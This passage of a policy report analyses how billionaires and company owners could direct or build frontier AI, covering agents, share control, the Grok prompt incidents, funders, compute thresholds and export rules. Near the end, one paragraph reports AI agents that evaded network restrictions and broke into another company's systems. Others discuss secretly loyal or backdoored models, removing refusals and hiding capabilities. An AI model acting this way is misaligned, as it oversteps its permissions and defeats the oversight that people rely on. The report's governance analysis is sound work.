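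In biology, a lead may provide much less protection. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very good model of proteins may not easily find a cure for a poison that someone designed with a weaker one. Some dangerous models may also need little compute to train. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took.

Followers can also catch up if a task has a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model is hardly more useful. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so the leader now gains almost nothing by spending more on the task. If planning a particular kind of attack had a similar ceiling, defenders would eventually lose the advantage of having a better model.

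Even a very large lead by the best AI models doesn't reduce N, the number of people who can start a harmful project. If a certain level of capability is enough to start one, everyone who reaches that level can do it. A lead also doesn't protect anyone from whoever controls the leading company.

Bernardi and colleagues think society should prepare for dangerous AI capabilities to spread. They report that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3, and they expect that individual citizens may someday be able to train models now considered advanced. Against cyberattacks on power or water supplies, for example, they suggest better detection of intruders, backup systems and plans for quick repairs. These measures work whether or not the attacker is wealthy, but they take years to put in place, so a lead of a few months is too short to start from nothing.

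### Renting agents

A customer who rents a closed model gets the best publicly available capability without buying any chips. They pay for what each agent reads and writes, so the price varies a lot between tasks. At an assumed $10 an hour per agent, 1,000 agents working day and night would cost about $88 million a year. Every billionaire on Forbes's list could pay that with less than a tenth of their fortune. A thousand software engineers earning $200,000 each would cost $200 million a year and work about a fifth as many hours.

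An hour of an agent's work isn't equivalent to an hour of an engineer's. A common measure of a model's ability is the length of task it can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Mozilla puts this at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The model fails half of the tasks that long, so someone has to find the failures. With 1,000 agents, that could be a full-time job for many people, or for more agents, which will also make mistakes.

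The model's developer is the main constraint on this route, because it can see what customers do and close their accounts. A customer who wants to avoid this can run an open-weight model on rented chips. Mozilla reports that the best open-weight model in September trailed the leading closed model by three points on a widely used index and cost 60% as much. The cloud provider would know how many chips the customer was using, but normally much less about what the agents were doing. If the customer owned the servers, no outside company would need to see the agents' work.

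### Whether agents can replace the staff

Some researchers expect that the need for chips, power and skilled staff will keep all but a few companies from building the most advanced AI. Kryś and colleagues think the largest cloud companies will probably stay ahead because they can quickly adopt any useful method that outsiders invent. These companies can also afford the very fast memory that often makes up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips.

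The opposing view is that staff are becoming a much weaker bottleneck because agents can do so much of their work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) finds rapid progress on the skills needed for AI research. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) says that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. If that is right, a person can now get that kind of work done without permission from a company that keeps its models closed.

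AI agents probably won't help one person overtake the leading companies, because those companies have better agents and far more chips to run them on. If agents speed up AI research, the companies with the most chips will gain the most. Replacing staff with agents also makes a project more dependent on computing power, which is hard for a newcomer to get.

AI agents make a bigger difference to someone who needs only existing capabilities than to someone who must develop new ones. A small group of agents could do much of the planning, programming and paperwork in place of employees who might refuse to take part. A company can train its agents to refuse harmful requests, but someone who modifies an open-weight model may be able to remove its refusals. For an unpopular project, having no employees who might object could matter more than saving on wages.

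Physical work is still a serious obstacle. An agent can help design an aircraft or plan a mosquito release, but it can't make Rolls-Royce sell an engine, and a skilled person still has to alter the mosquito embryos by hand. Agents therefore reduce the need for other people more in a software project than in most of the earlier cases.

### How AI compares with the earlier cases

The table lists training a frontier model separately from running a small open-weight model because the two have very little in common. The costs are rough, and what they measure varies by row.

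| Project | Upfront cost | Visible sites | Dependence on suppliers | Ability to copy | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratospheric injection | About $6.5 billion for one proposed fleet | Airbases and many flights | Very high, especially for engines | Low, since each fleet is expensive | Particles fall out within a few years, but stopping a large programme is dangerous |
| Ocean iron fertilization | About $2.5 million | An ordinary dock, then a bloom that satellites can detect | Low | High | The bloom fades, but nobody can recover the iron |
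| Private spaceflight | $300,000 for a small satellite, $70 million for a whole rocket | Launch sites | High, unless the person owns a rocket company | Low, since each satellite needs a launch | Depends on the orbit and the operator |
| Gene drive | Probably below $79 million | A laboratory that may attract little attention | High for skilled staff | High once a strain exists | Nobody has tested a way to undo a release in the wild |
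| Training a frontier model | About $210 million for a final run | Very large data centres | Very high for chips, power and staff | High if anyone publishes or steals the weights | The developer can delete a model only while it has the only copies |
| Running a small open-weight model | A few thousand dollars for a computer | None | Almost none after the download | Very high | Nobody can recall every copy |

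Training a frontier model is most like launching a rocket, because the site is hard to hide and the builder depends on a handful of suppliers that governments already know. Running a small open-weight model costs much less than spreading iron from a fishing boat, and it is even easier to hide because satellites can't detect a home computer.

Training a frontier model is expensive and hard to hide, but once its weights are published, other people can use it cheaply and without being noticed. Thomas Austin's release of a few rabbits in Australia was similar, because their spread no longer depended on his money or permission. Unlike rabbits, which breed without help, a model's weights do nothing until someone runs them. Running many copies of a large model still takes a lot of chips and electricity, so suppliers keep some control even after the weights are public. That control weakens as smaller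 models become more capable, and it is already weak over a person rich enough to own the servers.

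## Owners and funders who direct AI projects

Someone who controls a leading AI company can tell its staff to change a system that millions of people already use, without having to train a rival model or buy servers. This power comes mainly from voting shares, the right to choose directors, and ownership of the data centres. A funder has none of these by default, and usually has much less influence after handing over the money.

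### Ten votes per share

Many technology companies keep their founders in control by issuing two kinds of share. The public buys shares with one vote each, and the founder holds shares with ten. If a founder owns a fraction f of the company, all of it in ten-vote shares, and everyone else has one-vote shares, the founder's share of the votes is

10f / (10f + 1 − f) = 10f / (1 + 9f)

This is more than half whenever f is above 1/11, so a founder can control a company while owning just over 9% of it.

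Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, the owner of Facebook, without owning most of it. Meta (2026) reported that he had 60.8% of the votes on 1 April, and its share counts imply that he owned about 13.5% of the company. He could sell nearly a third of his shares and still have a majority of the votes. ICCR's *Meta SEC Filing* (2026), a document by shareholders who want stronger human rights policies, calculates that a 2025 proposal won more than 46% of the votes not cast by Zuckerberg. The proposal won less than a fifth of all votes cast.

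Zuckerberg's decisions also affect what other people can do with AI. In July 2024 he published an argument for releasing Meta's models with open weights. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". If he changes his mind about the risks, millions of people may gain or lose the ability to run Meta's best models on their own machines.

Elon Musk has an even stronger position at SpaceX. The company bought his AI company xAI in February 2026, so it now owns the Grok models, the social network X and the Colossus data centres around Memphis, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Musk has 82% of the votes, nearly all of them from Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Class B shareholders elect 51% of the directors, and only they can remove Musk as chairman or chief executive, according to SpaceX's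 *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Because Musk owns most of the Class B shares, nobody can fire him unless he votes against himself, as critics pointed out in a letter reported by Fortune (2026).

Directors owe duties to the other shareholders, but SpaceX's rules make those duties hard to enforce. Shareholders who want to sue on the company's behalf must together own 3% of it, which was worth about $53 billion at the offering price. To put most proposals to a vote, they need the same stake and must also solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk together hold only about 18% of the votes, so anyone making such a proposal would have to solicit Musk. A federal court has upheld a similar 3% rule for lawsuits at another Texas company, though SpaceX expects further challenges to such rules.

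### Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's board

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust to balance the interests of investors against those of the public. According to Anthropic, the five trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect and remove some of the company's directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, in which the trust would choose one of five directors at first and eventually three. The trust's appointees became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan joined (Anthropic).

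In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public under a structure that also leaves its founders with a great deal of power. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the filing creates five classes of common stock and offers only one for sale. Popular AI (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the seven co-founders get 50.1% of the votes on general matters through a single special share. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, because they and the employees together can overrule the trust. The trust takes over only once enough founders have left.

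This limits any one founder, since no one at Anthropic has the votes that Musk or Zuckerberg has. It limits the founders as a group less, because seven people who started a company together probably share many beliefs, which makes their judgments much less independent than those of seven strangers. There also seems to be no public case of the trust overruling them.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The board had the legal power to replace him but could not run the company without its staff. After a restructuring in October 2025, a non-profit foundation owned about 26% of OpenAI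 and had the right to appoint its directors. The events of 2023 suggest that this power, though legally strong, could also fail in a crisis.

### Owning the data centres

An owner of data centres may have power over competitors as well as over their own company. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing. Musk therefore controls some of the computing that a direct competitor depends on. He also has a strong reason not to cut Anthropic off, because its payments come to $15 billion a year, equal to about four-fifths of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. Anthropic also has other suppliers. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing listed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure.

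Owning the site can also make it easier to bypass other people's objections. In Memphis, xAI installed gas turbines at Colossus in 2024 instead of waiting for enough power from the grid. It ran them for about a year before the county health department permitted 15 of them in July 2025. Environmental lawyers had counted as many as 35 turbines at the site.

### What happened to Grok

Grok provides the best public evidence of how an owner or a single employee can change a deployed AI system. It answers questions publicly on X, so people quickly notice when its behaviour changes. Much of that behaviour depends on a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Changing the prompt takes minutes and requires no retraining.

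In February 2025 users found that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed this and said that an employee who had recently come from OpenAI had added the instruction without asking anyone, and that xAI had removed it. This explanation comes only from xAI. No public evidence shows that Musk knew about the instruction.

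On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The next day xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. It did not name the person. Musk had often made similar claims about South Africa, so many people suspected him, but this is only an inference. Some of Grok's replies referred to an instruction from its creators, which is weak evidence because models often explain their outputs incorrectly. xAI promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and monitor Grok around the clock.

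That June, Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and on 4 July he announced that xAI had improved it significantly. A few days later, xAI published a prompt that encouraged Grok to make politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and removed that line from the prompt. A Turkish court ordered some of Grok's content blocked, and a Polish minister said he would report the company to the European Commission. xAI later blamed a code change, live for 16 hours, that had brought back old instructions, including one about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Musk had publicly asked for a change in direction, but there is no public proof that he approved those instructions or wanted that result.

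Two days later, Musk's opinion was linked more directly to Grok's answers. Grok had named misinformation as a leading threat to Western civilisation. Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. The New York Times reported that the next day's version named low birth rates, one of Musk's main concerns. The newspaper also tested successive versions of the prompt and found that by 11 July they had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the political questions it asked. This doesn't prove that Musk wrote the new wording, but he announced the change before it happened.

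An owner may also influence a model without giving an order. Users noticed that Grok 4, released that same week, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as Israel. The programmer Simon Willison found no instruction in the prompt to do this. xAI said that the model, when asked for its opinion, looked for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. If that is right, an auditor looking for improper instructions would have found none.

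The most harmful episode began in late December 2025, when X users started asking Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. CNN, citing an unnamed source, reported that Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" and had recently objected to restrictions on Grok's image generator. If true, this would make him partly responsible for the weak safeguards, but it does not show he ordered anyone to allow these images. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made.

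xAI restricted image generation on X to paying users on 9 January 2026, and five days later said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok temporarily. The British regulator Ofcom, California's attorney general and the European Commission all opened investigations that month, and French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices on 3 February. These governments had power over X because it had users, and in some cases offices, in their countries. But they acted only after the images had spread, and restoring the safeguards couldn't recall them.

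### What a funder controls after the money is given

When Musk, Altman and others announced OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015, they said its backers had committed $1 billion. According to OpenAI, Musk eventually gave less than $45 million and other donors a little over $90 million, so about a seventh of the promised money arrived. A donor has the most influence while the recipient is still waiting for the rest of the money. In 2017 the founders discussed creating a for-profit company, and emails that OpenAI later published show that Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. The others refused, and he left the board in February 2018.

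Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, arguing that it had abandoned the charitable purpose he had paid for. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to halt OpenAI's restructuring before a trial. OpenAI completed the restructuring that October, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware had negotiated conditions. In January 2026 the judge ruled that a jury should hear Musk's case. Although Musk was the richest donor in the world and had excellent lawyers, he couldn't stop the restructuring before trial. A donor normally has no vote in a charity, and state officials are mainly responsible for enforcing its purpose.

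A funder can get more control by asking for it before paying. In 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The seat gave Open Philanthropy a say in decisions, and spreading out the payments gave OpenAI a reason to listen. Its formal influence ended when Karnofsky left the board in 2021.

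Recipients can also suffer when a donor's finances collapse. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, had committed more than $100 million to various causes, including AI safety, when FTX collapsed in November 2022. The fund's staff resigned, and many recipients never got the money they had been promised. Some who had been paid faced demands to return the money.

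Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and Meta director, made a much smaller gift with no conditions. In July 2024 he sent $50,000 in bitcoin to support Truth Terminal, a bot on X run by Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher from New Zealand. That October an anonymous person created a cryptocurrency called GOAT. The bot promoted it, and within weeks the coin's market value passed $1 billion. Andreessen said he had no role in the coin and owned none of it. His gift brought the bot attention, but nobody has shown that it caused the boom. After the gift, Andreessen could only decide whether to give more, since Ayrey directed the bot.

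### The case for private money

Private donors backed research on AI safety years before most governments took an interest. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, in January 2015, and by July it had chosen 37 research teams to share about $7 million. A government would probably have taken longer to approve grants for a problem that many experts then considered far-fetched. Britain did not set up its AI Safety Institute until November 2023. Open Philanthropy became the field's largest funder, and in February 2025 it offered about $40 million for technical safety research in a single call for proposals.

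This is a good argument for funding research that other people can check, use or ignore, but a weaker one for funding an AI developer. OpenAI's first donors said they wanted AI to benefit humanity, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who worries about AI risk, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Both companies have published valuable safety research, but they have also sped up the race to build more capable models. Whether these funders made the world safer depends on what other developers would have done if they hadn't funded the two companies, which nobody can observe.

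Founders who can ignore investors can choose caution, but they may still choose speed because they fear falling behind. Popular AI notes that Anthropic's structure could protect long-term research from investors who want faster returns, but Mowshowitz reads the company's filing as ruling out a unilateral slowdown.

### Whether leaders still need other people

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove a check on powerful people. Someone trying to seize a country has always needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep the government running, and any of them can refuse or warn others. If AI systems could do that work, a leader would need only the few people who control those systems.

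"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A leader could replace people with AI systems that are loyal to the leader instead of to the institution or the law. Someone inside a developer could secretly train a model to serve them, and the model might pass this loyalty on if it helped to train its successors. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to a system far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. The owner of an AI company is well placed to do all three, especially if AI agents replace the researchers who would have noticed.

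A harmful project is more likely to stay secret if it needs fewer people. Suppose it has k employees and each independently has a 2% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.98^k, which is about 2% for 200 employees and 82% for 10. Replacing 190 people with agents would then turn a project that almost certainly leaks into one that probably stays secret. Real employees are not independent, since a leader can hire loyal people and frighten the rest, so 200 employees provide less protection than this calculation implies.

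Owners still depend on their staff. SpaceX warns investors that it relies heavily on Musk and other key people, and that none of its key employees has a fixed-term contract. But staff don't always restrain a leader, and at OpenAI they brought one back. Half of xAI's 12 founders had left by February 2026, and the company carried on. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Stopping a training run takes many resignations, though a single one can warn the public.

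Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every important decision should have a named person who answers for it and a supervisor with the authority to stop it. They also ask companies to show that someone has used or tested the power to stop a system, because otherwise nobody knows whether it works. Staff who object would stay anonymous to the public. These measures would help most against an owner who needs employees to carry out an order, and less against one who could give the same order directly to AI agents.

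Suppliers are a stronger check for now, because even SpaceX doesn't make its own advanced AI chips. It plans to do so through Terafab, a project that also involves Tesla and is at a very early stage. Investors are a much weaker check on someone with Musk's voting power. SpaceX's AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025, according to Morningstar, but Starlink brought in nearly 70% of the company's revenue and can help cover such losses. Investors may also push in the wrong direction. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that investors have bet on speed, so companies that have promised them growth will find it harder to slow down.

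The state remains the strongest check on these owners. The US government provides about a fifth of SpaceX's business, according to Semafor, and it has police, courts and an army that no company can match. The check is weaker if a government depends on an owner's services, as Ukraine did on Starlink. It could fail if the government bought AI systems for its army that were secretly loyal to an owner, one of the dangers Davidson and his co-authors describe. Nobody has publicly shown that any deployed frontier model has such a loyalty.

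An owner who replaces people with AI also has to trust the AI. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got round network restrictions and broke into parts of another company's systems, without a human directing the individual steps. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand how serious it was until an audit in July. A leader who had dismissed most of the engineers might never have found out. This risk is a good reason to keep human staff, but an overconfident owner may overlook it, remove the people who might have stopped the owner or the AI, and could then lose control of the AI.

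## Rules on chips, cloud services and training compute

An owner who can overrule a company's directors and staff still has to get chips from someone else. Several governments have based AI rules on computing power, mostly with large companies or China in mind. These rules are much less effective against a billionaire with a private laboratory.

### Why regulators chose computing power

Algorithms and data are easy to copy and hard to count, whereas advanced chips are expensive physical objects that come from few suppliers and use a lot of power. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, the 32,000 chips in the earlier example of a frontier training run need about 45 megawatts, so both the chip supplier and the power company will know about the site.

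Regulators can also estimate training compute before there is a model to test. One method is to multiply the number of chips by the running time and the useful operations each chip performs per second. Another is to count about six operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text) in the training data. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²² operations. If a developer's figures from the two methods differ widely, a regulator has reason to ask questions.

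### How an unknown buyer would come to light

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. A know-your-customer check requires a supplier to identify the buyer and the purpose of the purchase, as banks do for their customers.

Suppose someone with $3 billion sets up a company with an uninformative name and asks a cloud provider for 32,000 chips for three months. The provider asks who ultimately owns the company, checks the answer and asks what the chips are for. It then multiplies 32,000 chips by 7.9 million seconds and 400 trillion operations a second, which gives about 10²⁶ operations. If that reaches the threshold, the provider sends the owner's name and the dates to a regulator, who can ask about safety plans during the training run.

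The check keeps a regulator from having to depend on the buyer to come forward, and the threshold keeps it from receiving reports on thousands of ordinary customers.

The United States doesn't appear to have a general rule of this kind. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report those training certain large models, but it seems never to have finalized the rule. The rule would not have covered an American renting chips in the United States. A 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

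### Applying the laws to a private laboratory

In this example, one billionaire owns a laboratory that trains a model with slightly more than 10²⁶ operations, uses it only internally and sells nothing.

| Law | Main test | Status in December 2026 | Effect on the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations, for a model on the EU market | In force | Probably none while use stays internal |
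| California's SB 53, basic duties | More than 10²⁶ operations | In force | Covered, but few duties apply |
| California's SB 53, heavier duties | Also more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including affiliates | In force | Depends on what else the owner controls |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Largely the same as California's | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California |

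The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

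These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act as adopted let the Commission impose fines from August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A laboratory without sales would face at most €15 million, which is under 0.2% of a $10 billion fortune.

But the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the EU market, so the private laboratory is probably exempt even if it is in Paris. The Act's preamble suggests that internal use can count as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights. Using the model to screen job applicants might bring the laboratory under the Act, whereas using it to plan a geoengineering project probably wouldn't. Giving the model away can also count if it is part of a commercial activity.

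California's SB 53 applies to a "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A "person" can be an individual. A billionaire's laboratory is therefore covered as soon as it starts a run intended to pass the threshold, but the law doesn't require it to tell the state that the run has started.

Most of the heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates include anyone who controls the developer and any other business under the same control. A private laboratory controlled by Elon Musk would count as large because he also controls SpaceX. A laboratory controlled by someone who had sold their company and kept $10 billion in small stakes in many businesses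 probably would not, since that person controls none of those businesses. It is less clear whether money from selling shares would count as a person's own gross revenue.

A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. The second duty is especially useful here because it applies even if nobody outside the laboratory uses the model. A smaller frontier developer has neither duty. It must publish a basic report when it releases a model, which a private laboratory never does. The only other rules that apply to it are a duty to report critical safety incidents, a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and protection for certain employees who report dangers. The law's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers.

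The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 suited this case much better, because it covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. Our laboratory would have spent about $210 million on its final run alone. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced that spending test with California's revenue test, so a rich owner can now spend far more than $100 million and still avoid the heavier duties. The amended law also requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases in California.

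Illinois has passed a similar law. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three states' laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), co-written by Marta Ziosi, defends this approach because governments still lack evidence about AI risks. Companies would design their own safety practices, and officials would check their claims. This seems reasonable for companies that officials know about, but officials can't check a laboratory if they don't know it exists.

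Even the reporting duties are narrow. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One likely reason is that the law counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the hack.

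In November 2026, California's government recommended going much further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing during training as well as before release, and state power to order an emergency shutdown. Standards for every company could close the revenue gap, but the legislature would presumably have to write most of these recommendations into law.

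### The rule on remote use of advanced chips

American export controls had long restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a third country's data centre. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a rule that it says is meant to stop companies from getting round the restrictions this way (BIS, 2026).

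According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer the chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The licence is for supplying the chips, so the rule doesn't require each Chinese customer to apply for permission to log in.

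"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip from 2022, has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. If each did 400 trillion useful operations per second, 760 H100s would take about a year to do 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold.

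The limit applies to linked data centres as well as single sites, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading a customer's work across a network. It also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Operators that already provided this much computing to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

A Swiss billionaire's company could rent 32,000 chips, about 42 times the threshold, without triggering this control, because the rule depends on where a customer has its headquarters. It would cover a Chinese billionaire's company in Beijing, but only because the company has its headquarters there. The rule extends export controls, which the United States uses mainly to keep technology away from particular countries and military users. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) likewise describes the rule as a restriction on China.

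The rule could still affect some rich people by accident. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. A European who wanted to build a data centre in Malaysia would therefore need a supplier with a licence.

The rule may also improve identity checks, since data centres must now find out who ultimately owns their customers. A separate policy from January 2026 goes further for chips that the United States allows into China, requiring the importer to screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely (Morgan Lewis, 2026). A government could extend such checks to all very large customers, though the new rule doesn't do this. The new rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including a control on exporting the weights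 of certain models. That control used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations (Kumar and Manning, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, 2025).

### Strong models below the threshold

Kaplan's figure of 10²⁶ operations for most of the Claude models released in 2026 is an upper limit. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Kaplan as saying that many used "considerably less" and reports Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes training after the initial stage. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

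This is a serious problem for California's threshold. Anthropic presumably remains a large frontier developer if even one of its models was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But a newcomer that matched the others with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of about $190 million, would not be a frontier developer, so it would have no duties under SB 53. The EU's threshold would cover the same model if the newcomer put it on the market there.

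Both thresholds also become less effective as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take fewer than 10²⁵ in about 16 months. backslashN worries that this will also undermine international agreements that monitor only the largest computing sites, because dangerous training could soon take place at smaller ones.

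As leading developers train larger models, a fixed compute threshold covers more of them. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Many of these could be far less capable than the best models at that point. A regulator could spend its time on them and miss a new, more dangerous model that is efficient enough to stay below the threshold.

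Training compute was easier to count when the EU drafted its AI Act. The initial stage of training then accounted for 90% to 99% of the total, according to Epoch AI. Developers now use much more compute for other methods, such as training a model to reason or training it on text written by another model, and many rules don't count all of this compute. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that many thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, even though these were plainly at the frontier.

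Training thresholds do not count the compute used to run a model. Someone with 32,000 chips could run a very large number of agents for years without adding to the training total. Someone who downloads an open-weight model may need no training compute. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a person who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the changes take more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, a third of the compute costs about $70 million, far more than it costs to remove the model's safeguards.

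### Training spread over many sites

A billionaire who wanted to avoid attention could split a training run between cloud providers. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, and it resembles splitting a large cash deposit to avoid a bank's reporting limit. If a run of 10²⁶ operations were split equally between 12 providers, each would handle about 8 × 10²⁴, below even the EU's threshold. The whole run would still count under the law, but the customer might be the only one who knew its size.

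When training is split across sites, each site trains its own copy of the model on part of the data and regularly combines its results with the others. Newer methods often reduce this communication by a factor of about 500. Kryś and colleagues report that the sites training INTELLECT-1, a model built over the internet, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. At that rate, there would be about 3,400 exchanges over three months, and a customer could make them less frequent or disguise the pattern. A provider might notice unusual traffic but would need information from other providers to explain it. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues judged that work on know-your-customer schemes was progressing too slowly to deal with this problem.

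Distributed training, in which one organisation controls several sites, differs from decentralised training, in which many people contribute computers and nobody is in charge. A rich person acting alone would mostly need distributed training, which is also better proven. OpenAI used several data centres to train GPT-4.5, while the decentralised models of the time had only about 10 billion parameters and performed worse than other models of similar size. Training INTELLECT-1, one of these decentralised models, took roughly 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶.

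A fully decentralised network would have no single operator that regulators could order to shut it down. Nobody had built one by July 2025, but a billionaire could speed up development. Kryś and colleagues estimated that the main start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million in total, which one person could match.

A buyer can also avoid cloud providers by buying chips and building a private data centre. A know-your-customer rule would then have to cover chip sellers, including second-hand sellers. Officials also cannot find every large project by watching the famous AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories at Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute.

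### Changing the threshold or testing capabilities

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold. At 10²⁵ operations, California's law would cover training runs costing about $21 million, and at 10²⁴, runs costing about $2.1 million. This would make it harder for a billionaire to stay below the limit, but it would also cover many start-ups and some university projects. If complying cost $500,000, it would add about 0.2% to the cost of a $210 million run and 24% to the cost of a $2.1 million run.

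A moving threshold would keep the number of regulated models manageable. It could, for example, cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning expect a rule like this to catch about 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. However, it would be the wrong way to control a capability that stays dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, because a model with that capability would no longer be covered once another company trained one 20 times larger.

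Capability tests measure the danger more directly than training compute does, and they could cover efficient models and modified open-weight models. But testers need access to the model, usually after the developer has trained it. A private owner who never plans a release has little reason to give them access, and a developer could train a model to hide what it can do.

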